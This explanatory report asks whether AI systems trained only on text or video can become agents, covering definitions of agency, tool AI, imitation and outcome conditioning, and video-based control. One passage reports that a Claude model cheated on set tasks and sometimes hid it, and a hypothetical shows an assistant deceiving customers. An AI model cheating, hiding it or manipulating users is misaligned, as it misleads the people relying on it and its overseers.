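# Can AI systems become agents by learning from text and video alone?

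## What is being asked, and what counts as agency?

Large AI models begin their training on recorded text or video. The language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict how passages continue, using an enormous amount of text from web pages, books and program code. Video models learn to predict frames in much the same way. During this stage, a model's outputs don't change the text or video it learns from, and nobody rewards it for completing tasks.

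Researchers disagree about whether training on text and video alone can produce an agent, meaning a system that can pursue goals or even has goals of its own. The answer matters for AI safety because many of the most serious worries concern systems that act to bring about some outcome in the world, and one old proposal for avoiding that danger is to build very capable systems that only predict or advise. That proposal is weaker than it looks if prediction alone can produce an agent. If it can't, agency comes from something developers add afterwards and could, in principle, leave out. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about the word "agency", which people use for at least four different properties, and the phrase "non-agentic data", which is nearly as ambiguous.

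### How the models learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The kettle began to", a decent model puts most of the probability on words like "boil" and "whistle" and almost none on "Tuesday". The training program then looks up which token really came next and computes a penalty, the loss, equal to −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. For a passage of T tokens the penalties add up:

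L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

An algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that reduces L, and repeats this over a vast number of passages. To write text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

The loss depends only on how well the model's prediction matches the recording. If a character would give terrible advice, a model that predicts terrible advice scores better than one that predicts good advice. The recording is also fixed. During training, the next token is always the one the original author wrote, whatever the model predicted, so the model is never trained on the consequences of its own output. Data like this, recorded without the learner acting, is called *passive data*.

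Developers call this first and largest stage of training *pretraining*, and its product a *base model*. A base model continues documents. If a user types a question, the model may answer it, or it may add more questions, as in an exam paper. *Post-training* covers everything developers do later to shape this behaviour. Some of it still trains the model to predict text, using hand-picked examples of helpful conversation. Some of it is *reinforcement learning*, in which the system acts, something scores the result, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning, the system's own outputs determine what it learns from next.

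However, reinforcement learning does not always teach a model to act over many steps. Levine, in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, distinguishes producing outputs that satisfy users from choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and argues that satisfying users does not by itself produce autonomous agents that can beat people at interactive tasks. A chatbot whose developers rewarded it for pleasant single answers may have had little practice at acting. Most agents in current use have had some reinforcement learning on top of pretraining, so we cannot tell from their behavior alone what each stage contributed. For example, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on problems it had been set and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. The page attributes this to training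 that rewards any cheating it fails to catch. If that is right, the case is evidence about the effects of rewards and tells us little about learning from passive data.

### Four things people call agency

Suppose a user asks a system to get four people from Lyon to Oslo by Friday for under 900 euros. The system searches the timetables, finds that the night train is full, works out a route through Copenhagen, checks the total price and books the tickets. This system has *agentic capability*, which means that when given a goal, it can choose and carry out a series of actions that achieves it.

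A system may be able to search for, compare and book travel, yet give up on getting a user to Oslo when the night train is full. Such a system lacks *goal-directedness*, which is the extent to which a system uses its abilities to reach a goal it has been given. From the outside, this looks the same as a lack of ability, since the trip isn't booked in either case. To tell the two apart, an observer has to test the component skills separately.

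A system has *goals of its own* if it has preferences about the world that persist across prompts and that no user or prompt supplied. If an assistant only names one railway company before the others, unbalanced training text would explain the habit. But another assistant might, without being told to favor the company, exaggerate a competitor's delays to one customer, hide a competitor's discount from a second, and book a third, who has ruled the company out, with a subsidiary that has a different name. That assistant has goals of its own, because it changes its methods to suit each customer but always steers them to the same company.

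The last property belongs to a whole system, so anyone who inspects only the model will miss it. For example, a model that only completes text can be run inside a short program called a *scaffold*. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a log of events so far, prompts it for the next command, runs that command on a computer, adds the result to the log, and repeats. The model only makes a prediction at each step and keeps nothing between steps, and the scaffold has no intelligence, but together they can work towards a goal for as long as the program runs.

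How much each of these matters for catastrophic risk depends on the kind of catastrophe. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reserves the term "full agency" for something that pursues goals and chooses its own subgoals, such as preventing humans from interfering. The post distinguishes a system that decides to kill people and plans how to do it from one that kills by accident or through misuse, and considers the deliberate case both more serious and easier to understand. A system does not strictly need goals of its own for the deliberate case, although they are the obvious ingredient. The post's definition requires a system to choose its subgoals but leaves open where the top goal came from, so a very capable and very goal-directed system could adopt the subgoal of resisting interference while pursuing a goal that a customer typed in.

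Agentic capability matters in every scenario where the AI does the acting. A system that cannot carry out a long plan is unlikely to take over, whatever its preferences. If it can carry out such plans, it is dangerous in the hands of a malicious user even if it has no preferences of its own. Goal-directedness determines how much of its capability a system uses, and is harmless in a system with little capability. Because a scaffolded system acts as a whole, a safety case needs to cover the whole system rather than the model alone.

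Some people doubt that these properties occur separately in practice. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about advanced AI, states its thesis in its title. "In the behaviorist sense" means judging by conduct: a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering towards it around obstacles. The post calls the point vague and almost tautological, and it is nearly tautological for the booking system, because finding the route through Copenhagen is steering around an obstacle. But the same system will steer the next customer to Naples just as persistently. The thesis therefore ties agentic capability closely to goal-directedness, but it would take a further argument to show that a capable system has preferences that survive a change of prompt.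 A system that plans equally well for any goal a user types in is the natural counterexample to that further claim.

### Three ways data can lack agency

People who call training data non-agentic may mean that it has no *action labels* (records of the action taken at each step, such as a key press or a motor command), that it has no rewards, or that no agent produced it or appears in it. Common kinds of data differ in which of these definitions they meet.

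| Data | Action labels? | Rewards? | Agent behind it or in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | For writing, yes; for the deeds it describes, no | No | Yes |
| Video of a person cooking | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed-camera video of falling rocks | No | No | No, apart from whoever set up the camera |
| Chess games with moves and results | Yes | Yes, if the learner treats the result as one | Yes |

Web text is the hardest row to classify. It has no rewards to train on, since pages come without scores and the loss measures only prediction. Yet people wrote nearly all of it to persuade, sell, explain or get a printer working. For a system whose only output is text, the words are also a kind of action label, because each one records what the writer did next. A novel in which a woman pours tea contains all the novelist's actions as a writer, though not the motor commands for pouring.

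Text also contains more information about rewards than the table suggests. According to a comment on a post by the essayist gwern (Gwern Branwen), rewards in text need not be as crude as "REWARD: +10 UTILONS". If a forum question gets three answers and the asker thanks the author of the one that worked, the page records which answer succeeded. A model can learn from such pages what success looks like, although next-token prediction does not train it to favour the successful answer.

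The two videos show why the presence of an agent needs its own column. Neither has action labels or rewards, so by those tests they are equally non-agentic. A model can predict the rocks from gravity, friction and the shape of the slope, but to predict the cook it needs the physics of pans and liquids and also how her actions depend on her goals. She walks to a drawer because she wants a whisk to make mayonnaise, and a model that has learned this sort of regularity can anticipate the walk before she moves. Removing action labels and rewards from a dataset therefore does not remove the agents from it, and agents appear almost everywhere on the open web.

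### Tool AI and the passive language model

The idea of an AI that is intelligent but not an agent is older than large language models. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed whether the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, merited donations in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One of his main objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent".

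Karnofsky's standard example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the driver takes it or asks for another. He described tools and agents as two-step programs that share a first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given existing data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. Many programs can run either way. Watson, IBM's quiz system, gave its own answers on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its candidate answers with their scores. He thought it was a category error to describe a program in tool mode as wanting something, and that such a program would have no reason to deceive anybody. Programmers can usually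 separate the calculation from the execution, so they can choose not to write the code that executes the action.

Karnofsky anticipated several objections. One was that a tool would have to collect data, which is already a form of action. He answered that a tool takes D as fixed and can report what further data would help. Another was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to wait for the institute's theory of safe goals, so the sensible precaution was security against such people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, discussed the proposal in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he preferred to call such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

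In this scheme, agency belongs to the second step, and so to the whole system, assuming that the first step is a calculation somebody wrote and can inspect. A language model fits this scheme badly because no line of its code scores actions against a parameter P. A trained network outputs probabilities, and what happens next depends on where the text goes. A command to delete a directory remains a suggestion on a screen until a scaffold runs it. Karnofsky conceded that some routes to advanced AI might rule out a tool mode, such as a "black box" emulation of a human mind. A network that has learned from a large share of what humans have written seems to lie somewhere between such an emulation and Google Maps.

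When capable language models arrived, many people were nonetheless struck by how tool-like they were. The models didn't appear to want anything, even though they could discuss almost any topic. Some people said that language models "turned out to be not very want-y" and asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds. MIRI offered its thesis about long tasks in reply.

The comments under *AGI isn't just a technology* contain a short version of this dispute. They date to about 2023, judging by their mentions of AutoGPT (an early scaffold) and OpenAI's plugins. One commenter had followed the debate since Karnofsky raised it and had almost accepted the thesis of a well-known essay by Branwen, that tools tend to become agents. But the commenter thought language models showed "a very surprising lack of agency", and as far as this commenter could tell, no alignment theorist had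 predicted the gap between intelligence and agency. The commenter therefore placed less trust in what theorists who had missed it said about what comes next.

A second commenter rejected the premise, arguing that language models have an enormous amount of agency. The commenter said this should surprise nobody, because developers trained the models offline on data that came solely from agents. This is called *behaviour cloning*, learning to act by predicting what a recorded agent did next. As examples, the commenter said that the models write plans without being asked and can usefully control robots with no extra training. The commenter added that in June 2020 it took someone a few weeks to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it autonomous, and that companies have been adding tools ever since because a model that can do things is worth more than one that cannot.

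The first commenter was right to reply, "Maybe we understand agency differently." The commenter granted that models will use tools if given them, but said they show no drive to change the world to their liking: "They react to stimuli, then go silent again." Most of the disagreement disappears when we sort the claims by the four properties, because they can all be true of the same model at the same time. Plans and robot control are evidence of agentic capability. The command line and the plugins are evidence about whole systems and about what developers will pay for. The missing drive is a lack of goals of the model's own.

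Both sides' evidence is somewhat weaker than its author supposed. The model is silent between prompts because of the program that calls it, and a chess engine also sits idle until its opponent has moved but still plays to win. "Solely from agents" is a slight exaggeration, since the web also holds data such as temperature logs. The commenter's description of language models as reinforcement-learning agents trained offline also fits poorly, because their training data has no rewards. Behaviour cloning is the better description, since it needs none, but it shows only that the models learned from agents' behaviour, not how much of the agents' purposefulness they acquired.

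A comment under the post by gwern gives an answer between the two. A model that learns from recorded data by maximum likelihood, the loss described above, should end up less goal-directed than one trained by reinforcement learning on its own samples. It should still be somewhat goal-directed, because it has to simulate goal-directed agents to predict them well. The loss dilutes this effect by making the model spread its probability over every plausible continuation, so the forum's unskilled posters count as much as its experts. Repeated rounds of reinforcement learning then give up some of that variety for quality. The comment offers no measurements, but it turns a dispute about a word into a claim that experiments on base models could test.

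## How can predicting text teach a model to pursue goals?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, once listed five ways in which a language model could come to behave as if it had a goal:

1. It may imitate an agent.
2. People may use it to predict which action would have led to a given result, and then take that action.
3. It may do some goal-directed computation internally because this improves its predictions, and the computation may carry over to other situations in ways nobody foresaw.
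4. Developers may train it further with reinforcement learning.
5. An outer program may have it predict the consequences of many actions and then pick the action with the best consequences.

Only reinforcement learning requires somebody to reward the model. Imitation and outcome prediction need only pretraining and a suitable prompt. The outer program is a kind of scaffold, and the internal computation would arise during pretraining if it arose at all.

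Christiano thought that imitation was probably the most common use of the largest models, and that it posed little danger as long as the person imitated meant well. Outcome prediction worried him more, but he expected people to use it because it can achieve more than imitation alone, especially once models become better than people at the task. He considered goal-directed computation inside the predictor much more speculative, but the most worrying of the five if it happens.

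### Predicting a writer who wants something

Suppose a customer's email to a shop begins with a complaint about a leaking kettle. She wants either a replacement or a refund, and so far the two are equally likely. She then mentions that she has guests coming on Saturday. If customers who want a replacement would add such a remark with probability 0.8, and customers who want a refund with probability 0.2, then by Bayes' rule the probability that she wants a replacement rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

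To predict what she writes next, a model can average over the goals she might have, weighting each by how likely it is given the text so far:

p(action | text) = Σ p(goal | text) × p(action | goal, text), summed over goals

Suppose a customer's mention of guests makes it 80% likely that they want a replacement and 20% likely that they want a refund. If customers who want a replacement go on to ask about delivery times with probability 0.9, and those who want a refund do so with probability 0.1, the model should predict that question with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A model that ignored the mention of guests would treat the two goals as equally likely and predict 0.5. Its average loss would be about 0.69, compared with 0.57 for a model that used the clue. Training therefore pushes the model towards working out what customers want, even though nothing in the data states any customer's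 goal.

Suppose the model is now used to write the email, and a program samples the question about delivery as the next sentence. That question becomes further evidence about the goal, and the probability that the writer wants a replacement is now 0.72/0.74, or 97%. The rest of the email will very likely read as if someone who wants a new kettle by Saturday wrote it. Neither goal was fixed at the start, and a random draw largely determined which one the email would express. A model trained on text by millions of people with conflicting purposes can therefore produce a passage with a single purpose.

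This is behaviour cloning, with each word counting as one of the writer's actions. But the formula is a rule of probability, so any network with the right outputs satisfies it, whether or not the network contains anything resembling a goal. To find out whether models represent writers' goals, researchers have to examine their internal workings.

### Authors inside the network

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) used a scheme from philosophy in which people's beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be lead to intentions, and intentions lead to actions, including writing. Training text records only the writing, but Andreas collected early evidence for his claim that language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text. He also claimed that these representations then affect what the model writes,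 as a person's state of mind affects what she says.

Andreas first tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both, contradictions included. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements that its author believed, without naming the author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the articles, then trained a *probe*, a linear classifier that reads a network's internal activations. From the activations at the fifth token, the probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. When he started the network from the average internal state for articles by the first type of author, it produced articles of that type 89% of the time. The network had learned to model each article as the work of a single author, even though the encyclopedia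 as a whole was incoherent.

For real text, Andreas relied on other people's experiments. In 2017, Radford and two colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit at a high or low value. In 2021, Li and colleagues studied models that read text adventures and descriptions of simple laboratory procedures. The researchers could determine the state of each object from the models' activations with up to 97% accuracy. When they edited the activations to represent a full beaker as empty, the models never went on to write an instruction to pour it out.

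The evidence about desires was weaker. It came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, models answered truthfully about 38% of the time. The figure rose to 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to be accurate, and fell below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so the models had evidently learned some correct answers that they gave only when the prompt described a writer who would give them. But the experiment looked only at outputs, and a model that had merely learned that sober-sounding text tends to be accurate would show the same pattern.

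By 2022 the case for inferred beliefs was fairly good, but the case for inferred goals rested mostly on an analogy with it. The encyclopedia's writers had no goals beyond stating what they believed. Andreas wrote that the experiments covered narrow slices of a writer's state of mind, and that the models often got even these wrong. One model wrote that its narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, and then that her mother always made it for her when she was a child. An author with a consistent memory would not write both. Andreas also noted that his encyclopedia network held no beliefs of its own, since it would contradict itself from one article to the next, but that it could be made to act like an author who did. In the terms of the previous section, imitating an author this way is a mechanism for agentic capability and for some goal-directedness, with the goal coming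 from the text.

He also expected such models to plan badly. Planning algorithms explore many branches and run for as long as the problem requires, while a network performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model can get around this by writing out intermediate steps, but those steps took up space in the prompt, which at the time could hold only a few thousand tokens.

### Learning from the prompt

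In the kettle example, the probabilities were known and only the customer's goal was uncertain. A model predicting text from the open web has to infer much more from the preceding text, such as the language, the genre, the author's expertise and the task at hand, without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*, and it allows a base model to translate a sentence after a user shows it three translated examples.

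*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that this ability follows from the loss. The total loss is a sum over positions in the text, and at each position the lowest average loss a model can achieve is the uncertainty that remains about the next token given all the earlier ones. For any source whose statistics don't drift over time, that uncertainty can only shrink or stay level as the text goes on. If the earlier text is informative, a model that comes close to the minimum must therefore predict better late in a passage than early.

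In one test, each sequence mixed filler words with occasional mentions of either Mr. Dursley or Mr. Wonka, always the same man within a sequence. The trained model was unsure of the name after the first "Mr." and confident after every later one. In another test, each sequence recorded flips of one coin from a bag of coins with different biases. With many coins in the bag, the excess uncertainty fell roughly as 1/(2n) after n flips, so doubling the number of flips halved it. A model trained on a single coin would not have learned to use earlier flips this way, because they don't help predict later ones when the bias is already known. Variety in the sources of the training data forces a model to work out which source it is reading.

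That includes working out what somebody is trying to do, when the training data contains many people with different goals. However, the result covers only prompts that resemble the training data. Riechers and colleagues leave open how well the ability extends to unfamiliar tasks, where an agent would need it most.

### Can an imitator outdo the people it imitates?

One commenter replying to Christiano's list added that a model copying people won't take superhumanly clever actions. A commenter on the forum post *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato* argues that imitators can surpass their demonstrators. Gato learned many different tasks by imitation and, according to the commenter, matched or exceeded its expert demonstrators on roughly a third of them. One reason is that experts have "trembling hands", meaning they sometimes slip at random. An expert who presses the wrong button one time in fifty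 gets through fifty presses without a mistake only 36% of the time. A model that has learned the expert's probabilities and always takes the most likely action avoids these random mistakes.

This works for errors that are rare and scattered. If most demonstrators make the same mistake, that mistake is the most likely action, so the model will copy it. To improve on what people usually do, a model needs some information about what worked. Copying also fails when the demonstrators acted on information that the recording leaves out.

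### Asking for a success

When a prompt implies success, a model trained to predict text can favour actions that work, even if it was never trained to prefer them. Suppose that people with a faulty printer restart it 70% of the time, which fixes it in 20% of cases, and reinstall the driver 30% of the time, which fixes it in 60% of cases. A model that predicts what people do next will predict restarting. But out of 100 attempts, 14 succeed by restarting and 18 by reinstalling, so if the prompt begins "Here is how I finally fixed my printer", the same model should predict reinstalling.

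*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to games and simulated robots. The training data were recorded episodes in which each step had three entries: the total reward still to come in that episode, the current situation and the action taken. The model learned to predict the action from everything before it. To use the model, the researchers gave it a high target for the total reward, carried out the action it predicted, lowered the target by the reward received, and repeated the process.

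In the simplest demonstration, the model was trained on recordings of random walks through a network of points, with a reward of minus one for each step before the destination. Although none of the walks was directed toward the destination, the model found the shortest routes when prompted for the highest possible return, because random walks are sometimes direct for part of their length and the model could identify those parts from the recorded rewards.

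The method also did well on harder tasks. Chen and colleagues compared it with plain behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards, on data from simulated walking robots, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100. On a one-legged robot called Hopper, asking for a high return helped little when all the data came from a single mediocre controller (67.6 against 63.9). It helped far more when the data covered a controller's whole learning history (82.7 against 27.6). Conditioning on outcomes mainly selects the good behaviour in a mixed record. Consistent with this, cloning only the best episodes did about as well when data was plentiful. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much smaller network without the transformer design matched Decision Transformer on most of these robot tasks, which suggests that the gain comes from the conditioning and depends little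 on the kind of network.

These recordings were passive data, but they included explicit rewards. The model conditioned on the rewards, and no part of training made highly rewarded actions more likely overall. On the web, a forum user's thanks can provide a similar signal, though less reliably, because people often don't come back to report failure.

### Why this falls short of choosing well

In the printer example, the best policy is to reinstall the driver every time, which works in 60% of cases. A model that samples its actions from the successes still restarts 44% of the time, so its success rate is 0.44 × 0.2 + 0.56 × 0.6, or about 43%. That improves on the 32% people achieve on their own, but by less than half as much as the best policy would. The model still restarts often because a common action can account for many of the recorded successes even if it seldom works.

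In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) worked out exactly how much this method can gain. A model that copies the actions found in successful episodes never has a lower success rate than the people or programs it learned from. At each decision, the relative gain equals the variance in success rates across the available actions, divided by the square of the average success rate. For the printer this is 0.0336/0.1024, or 33%, which raises the success rate from 32% to about 43%. When the actions have similar success rates, the gain is almost zero. Russo's example has two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and that the demonstrators chose equally often. Copying the successful choices raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to always choosing the better option.

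Repeating the process would improve the policy further. If the model used the new policy on many more printers and learned from the successes, it would choose reinstalling 79% of the time, up from 56%, and 92% after another round. But the data would no longer be passive, because the system would be learning from the results of its own actions. Developers use this technique in post-training, where, as Russo notes, they sample answers from a model, keep the good ones and train the model on them.

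Luck causes a different problem, which *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates with a small gambling game. The demonstrators choose equally often among a safe option that always pays 1 and two gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A model trained on these choices and asked for a payoff of 1 imitates the episodes that paid 1. A third of those were lucky gambles, so the model gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the safe option guarantees 1. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. When a Decision Transformer was tested on this game, it averaged −0.02 out of a possible 1.

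This is consistent with Russo's guarantee. The demonstrators received a payoff of 1 in half of their episodes, and the conditioned model receives it in 83%. The model has become better at what we asked for, but our request didn't account for how bad the failures were. Russo likewise notes that setting a threshold on a numerical score can increase the improvement, but that what improves may not be what the designer cares about.

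Paster and colleagues fixed the problem by grouping episodes by behaviour and conditioning on each group's average return. Lucky gamblers were therefore grouped with unlucky ones. The method achieved the best possible score in the gambling game and raised the score in the puzzle game 2048 from 0.57 to 0.81 of the maximum. However, it works only if the data includes the failures. If someone prompts a language model with "How I made a million in one year", the matching articles would include some by lottery winners but none by people who bought losing tickets.

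Extreme requests also require the model to extrapolate, because training has not determined what it should do when the target is far above anything in the data. A prompt for the diary of the scientist who cured ageing is one example.

### An experiment on goals that span many steps

The evidence so far covers how models represent an author's attitude, but not how they represent a goal that takes hundreds of small actions to reach. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google studied such goals directly in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025). They trained small models from scratch on recorded behaviour, so they knew exactly what the models had learned from.

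The experiments used two environments. In the first, an agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, and has to step on certain colours in a certain order. Stepping on a wrong colour ends the attempt. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant" has a similar task, walking to coloured areas by controlling the force on each of its eight joints. Every task is a series of subgoals, each of which is to reach a colour or, in the grid, a particular pair of colours.

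The training data recorded what expert agents observed and did, without rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels. The models learned to predict each next action and observation from the observations so far. The weight given to predicting observations varied by environment.

The researchers then trained probes to read which of four subgoals a model was pursuing from its activations in the grid. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% midway through the network. High accuracy is difficult because the first few steps towards red are often also the first few steps towards green. The probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as an episode went on and provided more evidence.

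A probe shows only that information is present, so the researchers also intervened on the models' activations. For each subgoal, they trained a small matrix U that changes the activations e in the middle of the network to e + Ue, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When they switched on a subgoal's matrix, the model pursued that subgoal until it reached it. Switching the matrices on in the correct order let the models complete new tasks with a high success rate, even though these tasks were longer than any in the training data and put the subgoals in orders the models had never seen. In the grid, for example, the recorded tasks involved visiting six colours and the new one involved visiting twelve.

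Until this point, the experiment used subgoal labels that the researchers supplied. They next built a second network, the *metacontroller*, to find the subgoals without labels. During training, it had access to a whole recorded episode, including the future, and it produced a short code that a decoder turned into a matrix U. A switch controlled whether to keep the current code or adopt a new one at each moment. The metacontroller was trained to make the frozen model's action predictions more accurate while putting as little information as possible into the codes. The switch ended up almost always fully on or fully off, and it turned on when the recorded agent moved on to a new subgoal, although the training objective did not directly reward rare switching.

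The codes also worked outside the episodes they came from. When the researchers inserted the code for "go to blue" partway through an ant's walk, the ant often turned around and headed for blue. The ant reached the chosen colour 36% of the time, up from 23% without the inserted code. For a transition between two colours that never occurred in the training data, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. Control was still far from reliable, which the researchers attributed partly to the noisy way they collected the codes. When they trained the metacontroller and the model together instead of freezing the model first, the subgoal structure mostly disappeared. This suggests that the structure came from the earlier stage of pure prediction.

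Finally, the researchers gave the system a single reward, and only if it completed an entire new series of subgoals. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the pretrained model, sampling actions one at a time, completed the series only about once in a million attempts. It kept reproducing the combinations in its training data, so it almost never had a success to reinforce. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to choose the codes and left the individual steps to the frozen model. An episode then required a handful of decisions instead of dozens or hundreds. If each code led reliably to one of four subgoals, for instance, choosing six at random would give the right series once in 4,096 attempts. This method, which they call internal reinforcement learning, reached a high success rate in both environments, while every alternative they tried failed to do so within a million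 episodes. One alternative, in which the metacontroller had no way to keep the same code over several steps, succeeded fairly often at first but could not use those successes to improve its policy.

In this experiment, prediction gave the model the ability to reach each subgoal, along with internal states that set the subgoal and maintain it over many steps. Prediction did not lead the model to combine the subgoals in the new order, so the researchers or the reward had to supply that order. The model also showed no sign of having its own goals, since it went wherever the inserted code sent it. The experiment is good evidence that agentic capability can develop without rewards, and that a small amount of later training can use it efficiently.

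It is uncertain how far this extends. The researchers write that their success "must still be taken with care" because the setting was so controlled, and they have yet to test the method on a large language model. The data was also unusually favourable. All of it came from agents pursuing subgoals, mostly successfully. The predictor could tolerate some random errors in the demonstrations, but the metacontroller became worse at finding the subgoals as its data became noisier. The ant's demonstrator had learned to walk by reinforcement learning, so rewards had shaped the behaviour even though the predictor never received one. Every recording also included the action taken at each step, including the force on each of the ant's joints.

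## Can video without recorded actions teach a system to act?

Most video comes with no record of the actions people took. A recording of Minecraft, a game about mining and building, shows a tree trunk break, but not which mouse button the player held down. A cooking video shows the whisk moving, but not how much force the cook applies. Language models mostly avoid this problem because they act by producing words, which are also what they learn from. A video model learns to produce frames, which a robot can't execute as commands.

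More video doesn't make up for the missing actions. Suppose two games look identical, but one swaps the left and right arrow keys. Skilled play would look the same in both, so a system trained on a million hours of recordings couldn't tell which key moves the character left, though it could find out by pressing one key. Some information about actions therefore has to come from outside the video, but it may be very little compared with what the video provides. Researchers have tried four main ways of supplying it.

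### Labelling the video afterwards

In 2022, OpenAI trained a system to play Minecraft from online videos, in a project called Video PreTraining. People first played the game while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. OpenAI used this small labelled dataset to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which predicts the action a player took at a given moment from the frames before and after it. The model then labelled the actions in a much larger collection of Minecraft videos from the internet. OpenAI trained a second model on these labelled videos by behaviour cloning, to predict each action from the earlier frames alone.

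The method needs less labelled data because recovering a past action is much easier than predicting the next one. If the view swings left between two frames, the player almost certainly moved the mouse left, and a model can learn this from few examples. Predicting that the player is about to look left is harder because it depends on her goal, which might be to find a cave or the door of her house. As with text, a model has to infer something about that goal to predict well, and it learns to do this from the large unlabelled collection. The labelled recordings provide only the link between keys and their effects.

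An inverse dynamics model can label gameplay videos with actions because all the players used the same controls. It can't label a cooking video with commands for a robot arm, because the cook never issued any. It also can't recover actions that have no visible effect, such as pressing the jump key when the character is already in the air.

### Inferring actions without labels

Another way is to have the model infer its own action labels from unlabelled video. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial on robotics, calls these labels *latent actions*. Each one is a compact variable that explains the change from one frame to the next.

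Suppose one network receives two consecutive video frames and picks one of eight codes. A second network receives the earlier frame and the code, and has to reproduce the later frame. A choice among eight codes carries at most three bits, far too few to describe a picture, so the networks do best when the code conveys whatever the earlier frame leaves most uncertain. In a platform game, the scenery is fairly predictable, and the main uncertainty is whether the character will run, jump or stand still. The codes can therefore work like buttons, even though the data contains no record of button presses. The metacontroller in the Google experiment on subgoals also learned short codes under a tight limit on information, but it learned them from recorded actions.

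In 2024, Google DeepMind's Genie used latent actions to turn videos of platform games into games a person could play. At each step, the person chose a code for one of these actions and the model generated the next frame. The model learned both how the game behaved and which moves were possible from video, but the human player chose every move.

Before the codes can control a real machine, somebody has to find out which commands produce the effect of each one, which takes some labelled data or experimentation. With eight codes and a gamepad, a few examples of each code might be enough, but a robot arm with many joints would need more. The codes may also capture something other than the person's actions, because the least predictable part of a scene may be a dog running through the kitchen while someone cooks, or the shaking of a hand-held camera. Zhang and colleagues describe latent actions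 mainly as a pretraining technique, which lets a model learn general dynamics from large amounts of video before developers adapt it to a particular task.

### Searching for actions that reach a goal

A system can also act without imitating anyone, if it can predict the consequences of its actions and search for an action with a good outcome. The predictor is called a *world model*. Zhang and colleagues point out that a world model alone is not a controller, so the system also needs a way to plan.

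In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta built such a system in two stages. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video with no recorded actions. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict a numerical description of the hidden parts. Because it didn't have to predict the pixels themselves, it could ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

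Assran and colleagues then froze this network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of robot arm video from Droid, a public dataset made by people operating arms remotely. The second network learned to predict the description of the next frame from the current description, the arm's position and an action. Every frame came with seven numbers giving the position and orientation of the arm's hand and the state of its gripper, and the researchers computed each action as the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The recordings therefore had action labels, as this report uses the term, although the researchers call them "unlabeled", meaning that they had no rewards, task names or marks for success.

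To make the robot do something, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system then runs a loop:

1. The first network converts the photograph and the current camera image into descriptions.
2. A program draws 800 random candidate actions, each of which would move the hand by at most about 13 centimetres.
3. The second network predicts the description that would follow each candidate, and the program measures how far each prediction is from the goal.
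4. The program draws new candidates close to the best ones and repeats the comparison, for ten rounds in all.
5. The robot executes the winning action, the camera takes a new image, and the loop starts again.

The quantity that the program minimises is

E(a) = ‖P(a, s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where P is the second network's prediction, a the candidate action, s the arm's position, z the description of the current image and z_goal the description of the photograph. The bars mean adding up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. Each action takes about 16 seconds to compute.

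Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of its training data. They compared it with Octo, a behaviour-cloning model. Octo's developers had trained it on over a million robot recordings with actions, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on all of Droid. Each success rate below comes from 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
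|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
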